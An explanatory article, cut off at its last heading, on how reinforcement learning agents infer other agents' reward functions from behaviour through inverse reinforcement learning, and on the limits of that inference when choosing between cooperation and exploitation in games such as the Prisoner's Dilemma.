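# Using inferred opponent preferences to choose between cooperation and exploitation in multiagent reinforcement learning

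## What problem does an agent face when it cannot see what another agent wants?

Multiagent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Usually an agent can see what the others do but not what rewards they get. It can still estimate their preferences from their behaviour, and use the estimate either to help another agent gain reward or to increase its own reward at the other's expense. Researchers often call the other agent "the opponent" even when it is a partner. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace this habit to early work on competitive games such as chess.

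The small Apple-Pear game from *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) illustrates the problem. Two agents, blue and red, move around a grid and collect fruit by stepping on it. Blue gets a reward of 1 for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and red gets the reverse. Suppose blue sees every move red makes but doesn't know red's rewards.

Suppose a patch has one apple and one pear, and when both agents go for the same fruit, each gets it half the time. If each agent takes only its favourite, each earns 1. If both go for everything, each earns 0.75 on average. If blue goes for everything while red takes only pears, blue earns 1.25 on average and red earns 0.5. Blue therefore earns more by going for everything, whatever red does, but both agents earn more when each takes only its favourite than when both go for everything.

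If red also prefers apples, with the same rewards as blue, the two returns add up to 1.5 however the agents divide the fruit, so whatever red gains from blue's restraint, blue loses. The map and blue's own rewards are the same in both cases. Only red's reward function differs, and blue can't see it, but it determines whether both agents can gain by cooperating.

Red's behaviour gives some evidence of what it wants. If red walks past an apple to reach a pear, it probably prefers pears. But it may have missed the apple, or left it for blue.

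### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

At each time step the environment is in some state *s* (in Apple-Pear, the positions of the agents and the fruit). The agent chooses an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward *r*. The reward function is the rule that fixes *r*, and it serves as the formal stand-in for what the agent prefers. The agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning aims at a policy with the highest expected discounted return:

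G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 six steps from now is worth about 0.53 now. We can also treat γ as the probability that the game continues after each step, which is useful for repeated games with no fixed end.

Many algorithms use a Q-function, Q(*s*, *a*), which is the return an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. An agent that has the Q-function of the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates that function from experience, so the agent doesn't need to know the rules of the environment. After each step, it moves Q(*s*, *a*) a little towards *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *s*′ is the new state and the maximum is over the actions available there.

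A Markov game extends the set-up to several agents. Each agent has its own actions, reward function and policy, and the next state depends on what all of them do. An agent's return depends on the others' policies, so in general its best policy, called a best response, depends on them too. If the others are also learning, that best response changes as their policies change. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that basic Q-learning can fail for this reason when an opponent adapts to the history of play.

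Markov games differ in how the agents' reward functions relate to each other. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's gain equals the other's loss. General-sum games, such as Apple-Pear, put no restriction on the rewards. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) places all three on one scale by letting each agent maximise its own reward plus a weight, here *w*, times the other's. An agent is altruistic if *w* is positive, selfish if it is zero, and hostile if it is negative. The game becomes common-reward when both agents have *w* = 1 and zero-sum when both have *w* = −1.

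In common-reward and zero-sum games, an agent that knows which kind of game it is in already knows the opponent's reward function, because it is the agent's own or the negative of it. The agent also has no real choice between helping and exploiting, because hurting the other agent also hurts the agent itself in a common-reward game, and helping is always a loss in a zero-sum game. The choice arises mainly in general-sum games, where either can benefit the agent. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) describe the added difficulty as working out whether the other agent's behaviour makes cooperation beneficial or leaves it open to exploitation. They also think that assuming access to other agents' rewards is often unrealistic and implicitly builds some cooperation into the setting.

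### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The standard miniature of a general-sum conflict is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a Markov game with a single state and two actions. Baumann and Morri and colleagues use the same payoffs, with the row player's reward first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whether the other player cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both cooperating.

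The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the social dilemmas, games in which everyone does better under mutual cooperation but each player has some reason to defect. Baumann divides these reasons into "greed" and "fear". Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, here 4 − 3 = 1. Fear is what a player saves by defecting against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. Other dilemmas have only one of them. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and a player defects only for fear that the partner won't turn up. In Chicken there is greed but no fear, since mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. The distinction matters when inferring preferences from behaviour, because a player who defects can still be one who would have liked mutual cooperation best.

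When the same two players meet again and again, a policy can depend on what happened before. Four simple strategies cover most of what one needs:

- Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the history.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and defects for ever after.

Over ten rounds without discounting, the row strategy earns the following against each opponent:

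| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| **Always-defect** | 40 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |
| **Grim trigger** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 30 |

Permanent defection is the best reply to an unconditional cooperator and a bad one to tit-for-tat. But a player who keeps cooperating cannot tell an unconditional cooperator from tit-for-tat or grim trigger. A trial defection would separate the unconditional cooperator from the other two, but how much the player loses by trying it depends on the opponent. Against tit-for-tat, a player who defects in round one and then goes back to cooperating ends with 28 instead of 30. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so the most the player can get is 13.

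Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but Baumann reports that later research found more forgiving variants can do better, because they stop one defection from setting off a long chain of retaliation. Unconditional cooperation does about as badly in practice as one would expect from the table. Morri and colleagues paired an agent that could only use its cooperative policy with a self-interested learner, and by the end of training the cooperator averaged 0.7 per round and the learner 3.7.

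Matrix games have a single action for cooperating, but in sequential games, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, cooperativeness is a property of policies and not of single actions. In Gathering, one of their test games, agents collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. In the version that *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* describes, two hits remove an agent from the map for 20 frames. A policy that often fires to keep its rival away from the apples counts as defecting, and one that rarely fires counts as cooperating, but a single step or turn counts as neither. An observer therefore has to watch a stretch of play before it can tell much about what kind of agent it is facing.

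### A model of the policy and a model of the reward function

An opponent model is an agent's estimate of another agent, and it can be an estimate of two rather different things.

The more common kind estimates the opponent's policy. The oldest example is fictitious play, from 1951, which counts how often the opponent has taken each action and treats the frequencies as the probabilities of its next action. Later methods make the counts depend on the state or on recent history, but the table of counts grows quickly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each round has four possible outcomes, so a table indexed by the last ten rounds needs over a million entries, most of which would stay empty. Neural networks compress such a table but still learn the same mapping from situations to actions. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular version, in which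 an agent learns a compact representation of the opponent's policy and uses it as an input to its own policy.

A preference model estimates the opponent's reward function and derives the opponent's behaviour from it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) distinguishes "subintentional" models, such as fictitious play, from "intentional" ones, which ascribe beliefs, preferences and rationality to the other agent. An early example in deep reinforcement learning is *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which each agent uses its own policy to estimate the other agent's goal rather than its strategy. Recovering a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning.

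Blue does not always need to infer red's rewards. If blue had a complete and correct model of red's policy, covering every state and history, it could compute its best response without knowing those rewards, so exploitation in principle requires only the policy. To help red, however, blue needs to know which outcomes are good for red and how good they are, and it may not know this even if it can predict perfectly where red will go. For example, to weigh a loss of 0.5 to itself against a gain of 1 to red, blue needs an estimate of red's gain.

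In practice no policy model is complete, so a preference model helps even a selfish agent. Albrecht and Stone point out that observed actions are hard to generalise when the preferences behind them are unknown. Suppose blue has only watched red on maps where pears lie close by, and the two then move to a map where the nearest pear is far away. A table of red's past actions has no entry for this, but blue can still predict what red will do if it knows that red's reward is 1 for a pear and 0.5 for an apple. With γ = 0.9 and time to take just one fruit, red should walk up to six steps farther for a pear than for an apple. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng made the general case for rewards over policies in early work on inverse reinforcement learning. They call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from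 humans*.

The same difficulty arises when an agent changes its own behaviour. Suppose red and blue have both cooperated in twenty rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Blue can't predict from the record of frequencies how red will respond to a defection, because blue has never defected. If red gives blue's reward the same weight as its own (*w* = 1), then mutual cooperation is worth 6 to it, a lone defection by either side 4, and mutual defection 2, so red will go on cooperating whatever blue does. If red is selfish and has cooperated only to avoid retaliation, it will probably stop. Each hypothesis about red's rewards predicts how red will respond, but both fit the twenty rounds equally well, so blue can't yet tell which one to use.

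A policy model can partly solve this problem if it takes the agent's own action as an input. Morri and colleagues train a network to predict how the opponent would respond to each action the agent might take, without estimating the opponent's rewards. The network can only be reliable for actions the agent has tried. To judge what the opponent stands to gain, they evaluate the agent's own Q-function with the roles swapped. This works when both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same way, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they found that it still worked when the two players' payoffs differed in size. In Apple-Pear, the swap would wrongly attribute blue's preference for apples to red.

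Inferring an opponent's reward requires assuming that the opponent pursues it more or less competently, which a policy model doesn't need to assume. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". A weaker version of the assumption lets the opponent make mistakes, but fewer of them when more is at stake. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) uses such a rule, in which the probability of a move rises with the exponential of its value times a precision λ. If red must choose between a pear worth 1 and an apple worth 0.5, it takes the pear 99% of the time when λ = 10, but only 62% of the time when λ = 1. At λ = 0, red chooses at random, so its choices carry no information about its preferences.

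How far one can trust the assumption that another agent is competent depends on the setting. In the version of Gathering that *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses, apples regrow faster when there are more apples nearby, so restraint benefits everyone. An agent that leaves apples unharvested may be protecting the supply, may have no use for apples, or may be bad at harvesting. A model that assumes competence excludes the last explanation.

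Competence also includes how well the opponent reasons about others. Yoshida and colleagues simulated a stag hunt on a line of 16 positions, where either hunter could catch a rabbit alone but catching the more valuable stag took both. Hunters who ignored each other's goals ended up at the rabbit, while hunters who modelled each other several levels deep converged on the stag. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so an observer who overestimated how deeply the first pair reasoned could easily conclude that they preferred rabbits.

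## How can an agent infer preferences from behaviour?

An observer can infer red's preferences by working out how red would probably behave under each reward function it might have, then looking for the reward functions that make its actual behaviour likely. This requires a rule that connects rewards to behaviour. In the usual rule, which Yoshida and colleagues applied to single moves, the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its value.

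### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the exponential rule to whole paths, where a path is the sequence of states and actions in one episode.

The observer first describes each state by a list of features, which are numbers that red might care about. In Apple-Pear, one feature could be 1 whenever red picks up an apple, and another could be 1 whenever it picks up a pear. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. Adding up the features along a path ζ gives its feature counts, f(ζ), so the total reward of the path is

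R(ζ) = θ · f(ζ) = θ_apple × (apples picked) + θ_pear × (pears picked)

Only the weights θ are unknown. Each path then has the probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

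Many distributions over paths have the same average feature counts as red's behaviour, but some of them also favour particular routes in ways the features don't explain. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, the most random one that still matches the counts, because it adds no preferences beyond those in the data. This choice gives the method its name and leads to the exponential formula above.

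The observer then adjusts θ to make the observed paths as likely as possible. The gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to move the weights, is simply

observed feature counts − expected feature counts

The observed counts are averages over the demonstrations, and the expected counts are what the model predicts with the current weights. If red picks more pears than the model predicts, the weight on pears goes up. The fitting stops when the two sets of counts match.

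Suppose red has time for at most one fruit per visit, and in 13 visits it takes a pear nine times, an apple three times and nothing once. With both weights at zero, the model gives each outcome a probability of 1/3. The gradient is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36 for pears and 0.23 − 0.33 = −0.10 for apples, so the first step lowers the apple weight. As the pear weight grows, the model starts to predict fewer apples than red takes, and the apple weight rises again. The weights settle at 2.20 for a pear and 1.10 for an apple. Their 2 to 1 ratio matches red's true rewards of 1 and 0.5. Their size reflects how consistently red chooses, because the formula has no separate precision λ.

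Besides demonstrations and features, the observer needs the transition dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state after each action. Otherwise it can't tell which paths red could have taken instead.

The expected feature counts take the most computation. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is feasible only in tiny problems. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards from the end of the episode and compute, for each state, the summed exponentiated reward of all the paths that continue from there. These sums give the probability of each action in each state. A forward pass from the starting state then gives the expected number of times red visits each state under the model. Both passes go through every state and action at every time step, and the observer has to repeat them each time it changes the weights. Two agents on a 10-by-10 grid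 have about 10,000 joint positions, and adding ten pieces of fruit that can each be present or gone raises the number of states to about ten million.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on taxi routes in Pittsburgh, with over 300,000 road segments as states and 22 features such as road type and turns. To save time, they compared each route only with a limited set of reasonably good alternatives. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, a modest improvement on the 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route.

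The weighted sum is also limiting, since preferences may combine features in other ways. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes an extension in which a neural network computes the reward and learns from the same difference between observed and expected counts.

When transitions are random, the path formula becomes an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. This assumption is harder to accept in a game because blue's moves are part of the environment's uncertainty from red's point of view, and red may well choose its path according to what it expects blue to do.

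### Bayesian inference over candidate rewards

Maximum entropy IRL ends with a single set of weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the aim as a distribution over reward functions, but the distribution in its derivation is over paths. An agent that is deciding whether to trust another also needs to know how certain its estimate is. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, provides this by keeping a probability for every candidate reward function R:

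P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the observer's belief about R before it sees any behaviour. For the likelihood, the observer usually assumes that the other agent is noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational". Such an agent picks action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to exp(λQ(*s*, *a*)), where Q is the Q-function of the best policy under R.

This rule compares actions rather than whole paths, so it can assign different probabilities from the path formula. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The path formula gives each route a probability of 1/3. The action rule splits the probability evenly at the first junction and again at the second, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. If a driver took all three routes equally often, an observer using the action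 rule would conclude that the driver liked the shared stretch. In the taxi test, though, the action rule did almost as well as the path formula, matching 77.3% of the distance.

To see how the beliefs change, suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of reward so that another agent gains 3. Its weight *w* on the other agent's reward could be 1, 0 or −1, each judged equally likely before it acts. Giving is worth −1 + 3*w* to it, and refusing is worth 0. With two options and λ = 1, the Boltzmann rule reduces to a logistic function, so the probability of giving is 1 / (1 + exp(−difference)), where the difference is the value of giving minus the value of refusing.

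| | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0 | *w* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of giving** | 2 | −1 | −4 |
| **Probability of giving** | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| **Belief after one gift** | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| **Belief after one refusal** | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

After a gift, the observer's belief in *w* = 1 is 0.88 divided by the sum of the three probabilities of giving. The prior cancels out because it is the same for all three values of *w*.

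A gift is good evidence of altruism and nearly rules out spite. A refusal is strong evidence against altruism but barely separates selfishness from spite, since a selfish agent refuses 73% of the time and a spiteful one 98%. Starting from even odds between the two, an observer would need eleven refusals in a row before spite became 20 times as likely as selfishness. If giving did not reduce its own reward, a selfish agent would be indifferent and refuse only half the time, and five refusals would be enough.

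The result also depends on the assumed precision. With λ = 5, a single gift would raise the belief in *w* = 1 to 0.99, but a refusal would leave selfishness and spite at about 0.50 each, because a selfish agent that hardly ever makes mistakes refuses about as reliably as a spiteful one. In the table, a refusal is slight evidence of spite only because a selfish agent might give by mistake.

With three types and known payoffs, the calculation takes a few multiplications. In a sequential game, the observer has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward function to get its Q-values, so it can consider only a short list or a sample of candidates. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* addresses the case where both the private rewards and *w* are unknown. The Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that cooperates with those it believes to be cooperative, uses the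 same kind of updating.

### When the observed agent is reacting to others

The gift example assumed that the giver expected nothing back. Suppose a selfish agent is certain the recipient will return the favour. Giving lowers its payoff by 1 and the returned gift raises it by 3, so giving is worth 2 to it, the same as to an agent with *w* = 1 who expects nothing back. Both agents give 88% of the time, so an observer can't tell them apart however many of these gifts it sees. To infer *w*, the observer has to know or assume what the giver expected the other agent to do.

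In game theory, an assumption about how the players' policies fit together is a solution concept. The best known is the Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, define five variants of the two-player inference problem, each with a different solution concept:

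- In a utilitarian cooperative strategy, the players maximise their total reward, even if one of them loses by it.
- An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which a player is never worse off when the other one changes its policy.
- A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player the most it could get from any joint action.
- In a utilitarian correlated equilibrium, the players can follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Neither gains by disobeying it, and their total reward is the highest that any such arrangement allows.
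- A utilitarian Nash equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium with the highest total reward.

The same behaviour can lead to different conclusions about preferences, depending on which solution concept the observer assumes. Suppose an observer sees two agents cooperate in a single round of a game with unknown payoffs. If it assumes a cooperative strategy, it learns that mutual cooperation has the highest total reward, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it assumes a Nash equilibrium, it learns that neither agent could have gained by defecting alone, which rules out the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it assumes a coordination equilibrium, it learns that mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each agent, as in Stag Hunt. Lin and colleagues argue that the observer must know the solution concept in advance, because it can't infer the concept from the agents' actions.

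They tested four of the variants on two small grid games in which two agents try to get home without colliding. The table shows the error in the inferred rewards for the first game; an error of 0 is a perfect match. It compares their method with one that treats the other agent as part of the environment, and with an older one that assumes the agents play a Nash equilibrium but doesn't specify which one.

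| What the agents played | Concept known | Other agent as environment | Unspecified Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative strategy** | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| **Coordination equilibrium** | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| **Utilitarian correlated equilibrium** | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
| **Utilitarian Nash equilibrium** | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

Knowing the equilibrium concept helped a great deal, but the conditions were ideal. The observer had the agents' complete policies for all 72 states of this game, and the agents had learned with an algorithm designed to reach exactly that equilibrium. When Lin and colleagues hid the policies in ten of the states and filled the gaps with random choices, the error for the utilitarian Nash equilibrium rose from 0 to 0.116, which is higher than the older method's error with complete information.

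In tests of the adversarial equilibrium on a simplified soccer game, the results depended heavily on the observer's initial assumptions. When the observer started with detailed assumptions about which positions and shots were valuable, an agent using the inferred rewards played evenly against one that knew the true rewards, winning about 25% of games and losing about 25%. With vague initial assumptions, the agent using inferred rewards won no games and lost 32%.

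A game can also have several equilibria, so one set of reward functions predicts several behaviours. Bayesian inference then has no definite likelihood. Noise in the players' choices can remove this problem. Etesami and Straehle (2020), in *Non-cooperative Multi-agent Systems with Exploring Agents*, assume that every agent follows the Boltzmann rule and takes into account that the others do too. They prove that only one set of policies fits this description if the rewards are small enough.

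However, their condition is strict. For two agents with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, it requires every reward to be at most about 0.0028, so an agent choosing between two actions would take the better one at most 51.4% of the time. Etesami and Straehle note that scaling the rewards down can meet the condition, but this makes the agents act almost at random unless λ is increased to compensate. They also offer an alternative that allows larger rewards.

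Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer rewards for one player at a time. They hold the other players' policies fixed at what the demonstrations show and run ordinary single-agent IRL, which avoids computing equilibria. If the demonstrators were at a Nash equilibrium, their policies are also an approximate equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

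In a sequential game, the observer first has to estimate the other players' policies, and small errors can add up. Fu and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of these errors. With two players, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the bound allows an error of 0.01 in the estimated action probabilities to shift a player's return by up to 4, out of a maximum of 10. This is a worst case, and their method did much better in Keep-Away, a game in which one agent tries to reach a landmark while another pushes it away. Neither player could have gained more than about 0.07 by changing its learned policy, compared with 0.01 for the demonstrators and 41 for random play. But direct imitation of the demonstrators scored 0.03 on the same measure without inferring any rewards, so good behaviour here is weak evidence that the inferred rewards are right.

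Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, combine the one-player-at-a-time idea with noisy choice. In their algorithm, multi-agent marginal Q-learning, each agent has a Q-function for its own actions only, averaged over what the others are likely to do:

Q̄ᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ) = average of Qᵢ(*s*, *a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) over the others' actions *a*₋ᵢ

Each agent then follows the Boltzmann rule on its averaged Q-function, and the algorithm adjusts these functions until the resulting policies fit the demonstrations. Each Q-value minus the discounted future value gives the immediate reward, which is also averaged over the other agents' actions. A separate network learns a full reward function that matches these averages.

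They tested the algorithm in three simulated environments. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, worth 1 each, and purple gems, worth 6 each. They can only pick up purple gems when both are standing on one at once. In Overcooked, two cooks share a reward for each soup they deliver. In the third, four cars cross an intersection, and each is rewarded for arriving and penalised for crashing. The table shows average returns, which are per agent in Gems. The rival methods are a multiagent version of IQ-Learn, a related Q-function method; adversarial IRL, which trains a reward model and the agents' policies against each other; and direct imitation.

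| | Demonstrators | Marginal Q-learning | Multi-agent IQ-Learn | Adversarial IRL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gems** | 14.42 | 13.05 | 11.45 | 2.04 | 4.45 |
| **Overcooked** | 24.3 | 13.23 | 8.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Intersection** | 1.72 | 1.71 | 0.31 | −1.62 | −0.14 |

Agents trained with marginal Q-learning nearly matched the demonstrators' return in two environments and reached a little over half of it in Overcooked. In Gems, the agents trained with IQ-Learn went only for purple gems. Those trained with marginal Q-learning also picked up gems of their own colour along the way, so they had learned both the shared and the private part of the reward. Haynam and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards with the true ones and reported errors 3 to 300 times smaller than those of the rival methods. They used only trained agents as demonstrators and acknowledge that people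 may have biases that the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture.

Marginal Q-learning, as tested, also needs to try out its policies in the environment, which is impossible with only a recording. In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from recordings alone. Their method represents the solution concept as a belief that each agent has about the others. In an equilibrium, this belief matches what the others do. If the agents reason only a few levels deep, each expects the others to reason one level less deeply than it does. In practice, Zhang and colleagues set the belief to the others' recorded behaviour. An animal that misjudged its companions would therefore appear to have preferences it doesn't have.

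In simulations with discrete actions, the method outperformed earlier ones. It also inferred different rewards for leaders and followers from recordings of animals foraging together. Nobody knows the animals' true rewards, so this result cannot be checked directly.

### Inferring preferences during play

An agent playing a game has to act before it has seen much. Bayesian inference suits this because the belief after one observation serves as the prior for the next. If the agent in the gift example gives once and then refuses once, the observer's beliefs in *w* = 1, 0 and −1 become about 0.33, 0.62 and 0.06. They would be the same if the refusal had come first, so an observer that assumes a fixed *w* can't notice that the other agent is becoming less generous.

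Maximum entropy IRL also has an online version. In *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner takes one gradient step after each new batch of demonstrations instead of waiting for the full set.

During play, the observer's actions also affect what it sees. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that opens doors for a person walking through a maze. The robot has to infer the person's destination, but the person can only go through the doors that the robot opens. Earlier work on such problems mostly assumed that the two agents had identical or exactly opposite rewards, but Mao and colleagues allow any relation between the rewards.

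Mao and colleagues' algorithm has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner plays its current policy against the other agent (the "expert") and fits a reward function that makes the observed play as likely as possible. In the outer loop, the learner changes its own policy to get more reward, taking into account that the change will affect what it observes and therefore its estimate of the expert's rewards. Mao and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K after K rounds of the outer loop, so halving the error bound takes about four times as many rounds. In four experiments, the algorithm performed about as well as methods that had extra information. Both the algorithm and the proof require the expert's reward function to stay the same.

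### One's own reward function as a stand-in

All these methods must predict how the other agent would behave under each candidate reward function. An agent can avoid much of that work by considering what it would do in the other's place. The simplest version is the role swap that Morri and colleagues use, which assumes that both agents rank the outcomes the same way.

*Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described a more flexible version. An agent's policy network takes a goal as one of its inputs. To predict the other agent's next action, the agent runs the same network from the other's position, with a guess at the other's goal in place of its own. It then adjusts the guess until the network's predictions fit the actions it has observed. Blue could learn this way that red wants pears, because blue's own network specifies how to act when the goal is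 pears.

This method is fast enough to use during play, since the agent has already done the planning while training its own policy. But it can only infer goals that the network has learned to pursue, and both agents need similar abilities. If red moves more slowly than blue, blue may take red's failure to reach a distant pear as a sign that red doesn't want it.

An agent can also start by assuming that the other agent probably shares its preferences, then revise that assumption as it observes behaviour. Suppose an agent with *w* = 1 in the gift example assigns a probability of 0.8 to the other agent being like itself, and 0.1 to each of the other two types. After one refusal, the probability that the other agent is like itself falls to 0.36, slightly below the probability that it is spiteful, which rises to 0.37.

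## When does behaviour fail to reveal preferences?

Watching an opponent for longer improves most estimates of its rewards, but some uncertainty remains however much the observer sees. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable, because several of them lead to exactly the same behaviour. The observer then has to choose between them on other grounds, such as an assumption about how competent the opponent is.

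### The scale of the rewards

In the earlier example with 13 visits, the fitted weights were 2.20 for a pear and 1.10 for an apple. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 with a precision λ of 2.2 would fit red's choices equally well, and so would rewards of 10 and 5 with λ = 0.22. Red's behaviour depends only on the rewards multiplied by λ, so it can't show how large the rewards are.

Red's choices don't reveal the scale of its reward function, which matters if blue wants to maximise the total reward of both agents. Suppose blue can give up a pear worth 0.5 to itself so that red gets it. Blue should do this if the pear is worth 1 to red, but not if it is worth 0.1, and red's choices fit both values. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the ambiguity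 unproblematic because rescaling a reward function doesn't change which outcomes the agent prefers. That is right as long as only red's own choices matter.

The scale also affects estimates of *w*. In the gift example, the recipient gained 3. If the gain is really 6, a weight of 0.5 explains the gift as well as a weight of 1 did before.

### Potential-based shaping

Suppose red can take an apple at once for a reward of 0.5, or step onto a path and pick a pear one step later. If the pear is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, taking the path is worth 0.9, so red will usually choose the pear. If red instead got 0.9 for stepping onto the path and nothing for the pear, taking the path would still be worth 0.9, and red would behave the same way at any level of precision. An observer therefore can't tell from these choices whether red values the pear or stepping onto the path.

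This is an example of potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards to

R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Each step adds the discounted Φ of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole episode, all the Φ terms cancel except that of the starting state, which red can't influence. In the example, Φ is 1 on the path and 0 elsewhere.

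When transitions are random, moving reward between an action's possible next states also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the average reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this redistribution in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities left if the agent follows the Boltzmann rule and the observer knows its full policy, its λ, its discount factor and the dynamics. The remaining candidate reward functions all rank every possible policy in the same order, so the observer can use any of them while the environment stays the same. An agent that always acts optimally reveals less, because its choices show which action is best but not how much worse the others are.

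Two reward functions that explain an agent's behaviour equally well can lead to different predictions when the environment changes. If blue brings a pear to red, an observer who thinks red likes pears expects it to take the pear, while one who thinks red likes paths expects it to prefer an apple. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, two such reward functions can rank policies in opposite orders.

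This problem is hard to avoid in a game because blue's behaviour is part of red's environment, and the dynamics red faces change whenever blue changes its policy. Blue usually infers red's rewards to choose a new policy, and adopting that policy can make the differences between the candidate reward functions matter.

### Several equilibria and unvisited states

Suppose there are two patches of fruit, and agents who go to the same patch share it equally. Red always goes south and blue always goes north. If red switched, it would get half of the northern patch, so its behaviour shows only that the southern patch is worth at least half as much to it as the northern one, not that it prefers the southern patch. If the patches are equally good, the agents could just as well have settled on the opposite arrangement.

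Villin and Dimitrakakis, in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that noisy choice removes this ambiguity. They assume a quantal response equilibrium, the noisy equilibrium that Etesami and Straehle studied, and state that each set of rewards has only one. This isn't true in general. With two patches worth 1 each and λ = 10, there is one equilibrium in which red goes south and blue goes north, each about 99.3% of the time, another with the patches swapped, and a third in which both choose at random. This is why Etesami and Straehle's proof of uniqueness needed very small rewards.

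An observer also learns little about places the opponent never goes. Suppose red has time for one fruit, picks a pear one step away, and never walks to a bush ten steps away. With γ = 0.9, a competent red would make the trip if the fruit on the bush were worth more than about 2.6 pears, so red's choice is consistent with any value below that. If blue has always blocked the way to the bush, red's behaviour doesn't even set an upper limit. Similarly, if both agents have always cooperated, the observer learns little about red's preferences in the situation after a first defection.

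Villin and Dimitrakakis use a prior that assigns no special reward to unvisited states, which they consider safer than assuming incentives there. This assumption may be reasonable, but it adds no evidence about the rewards in those states.

### Preferences or competence

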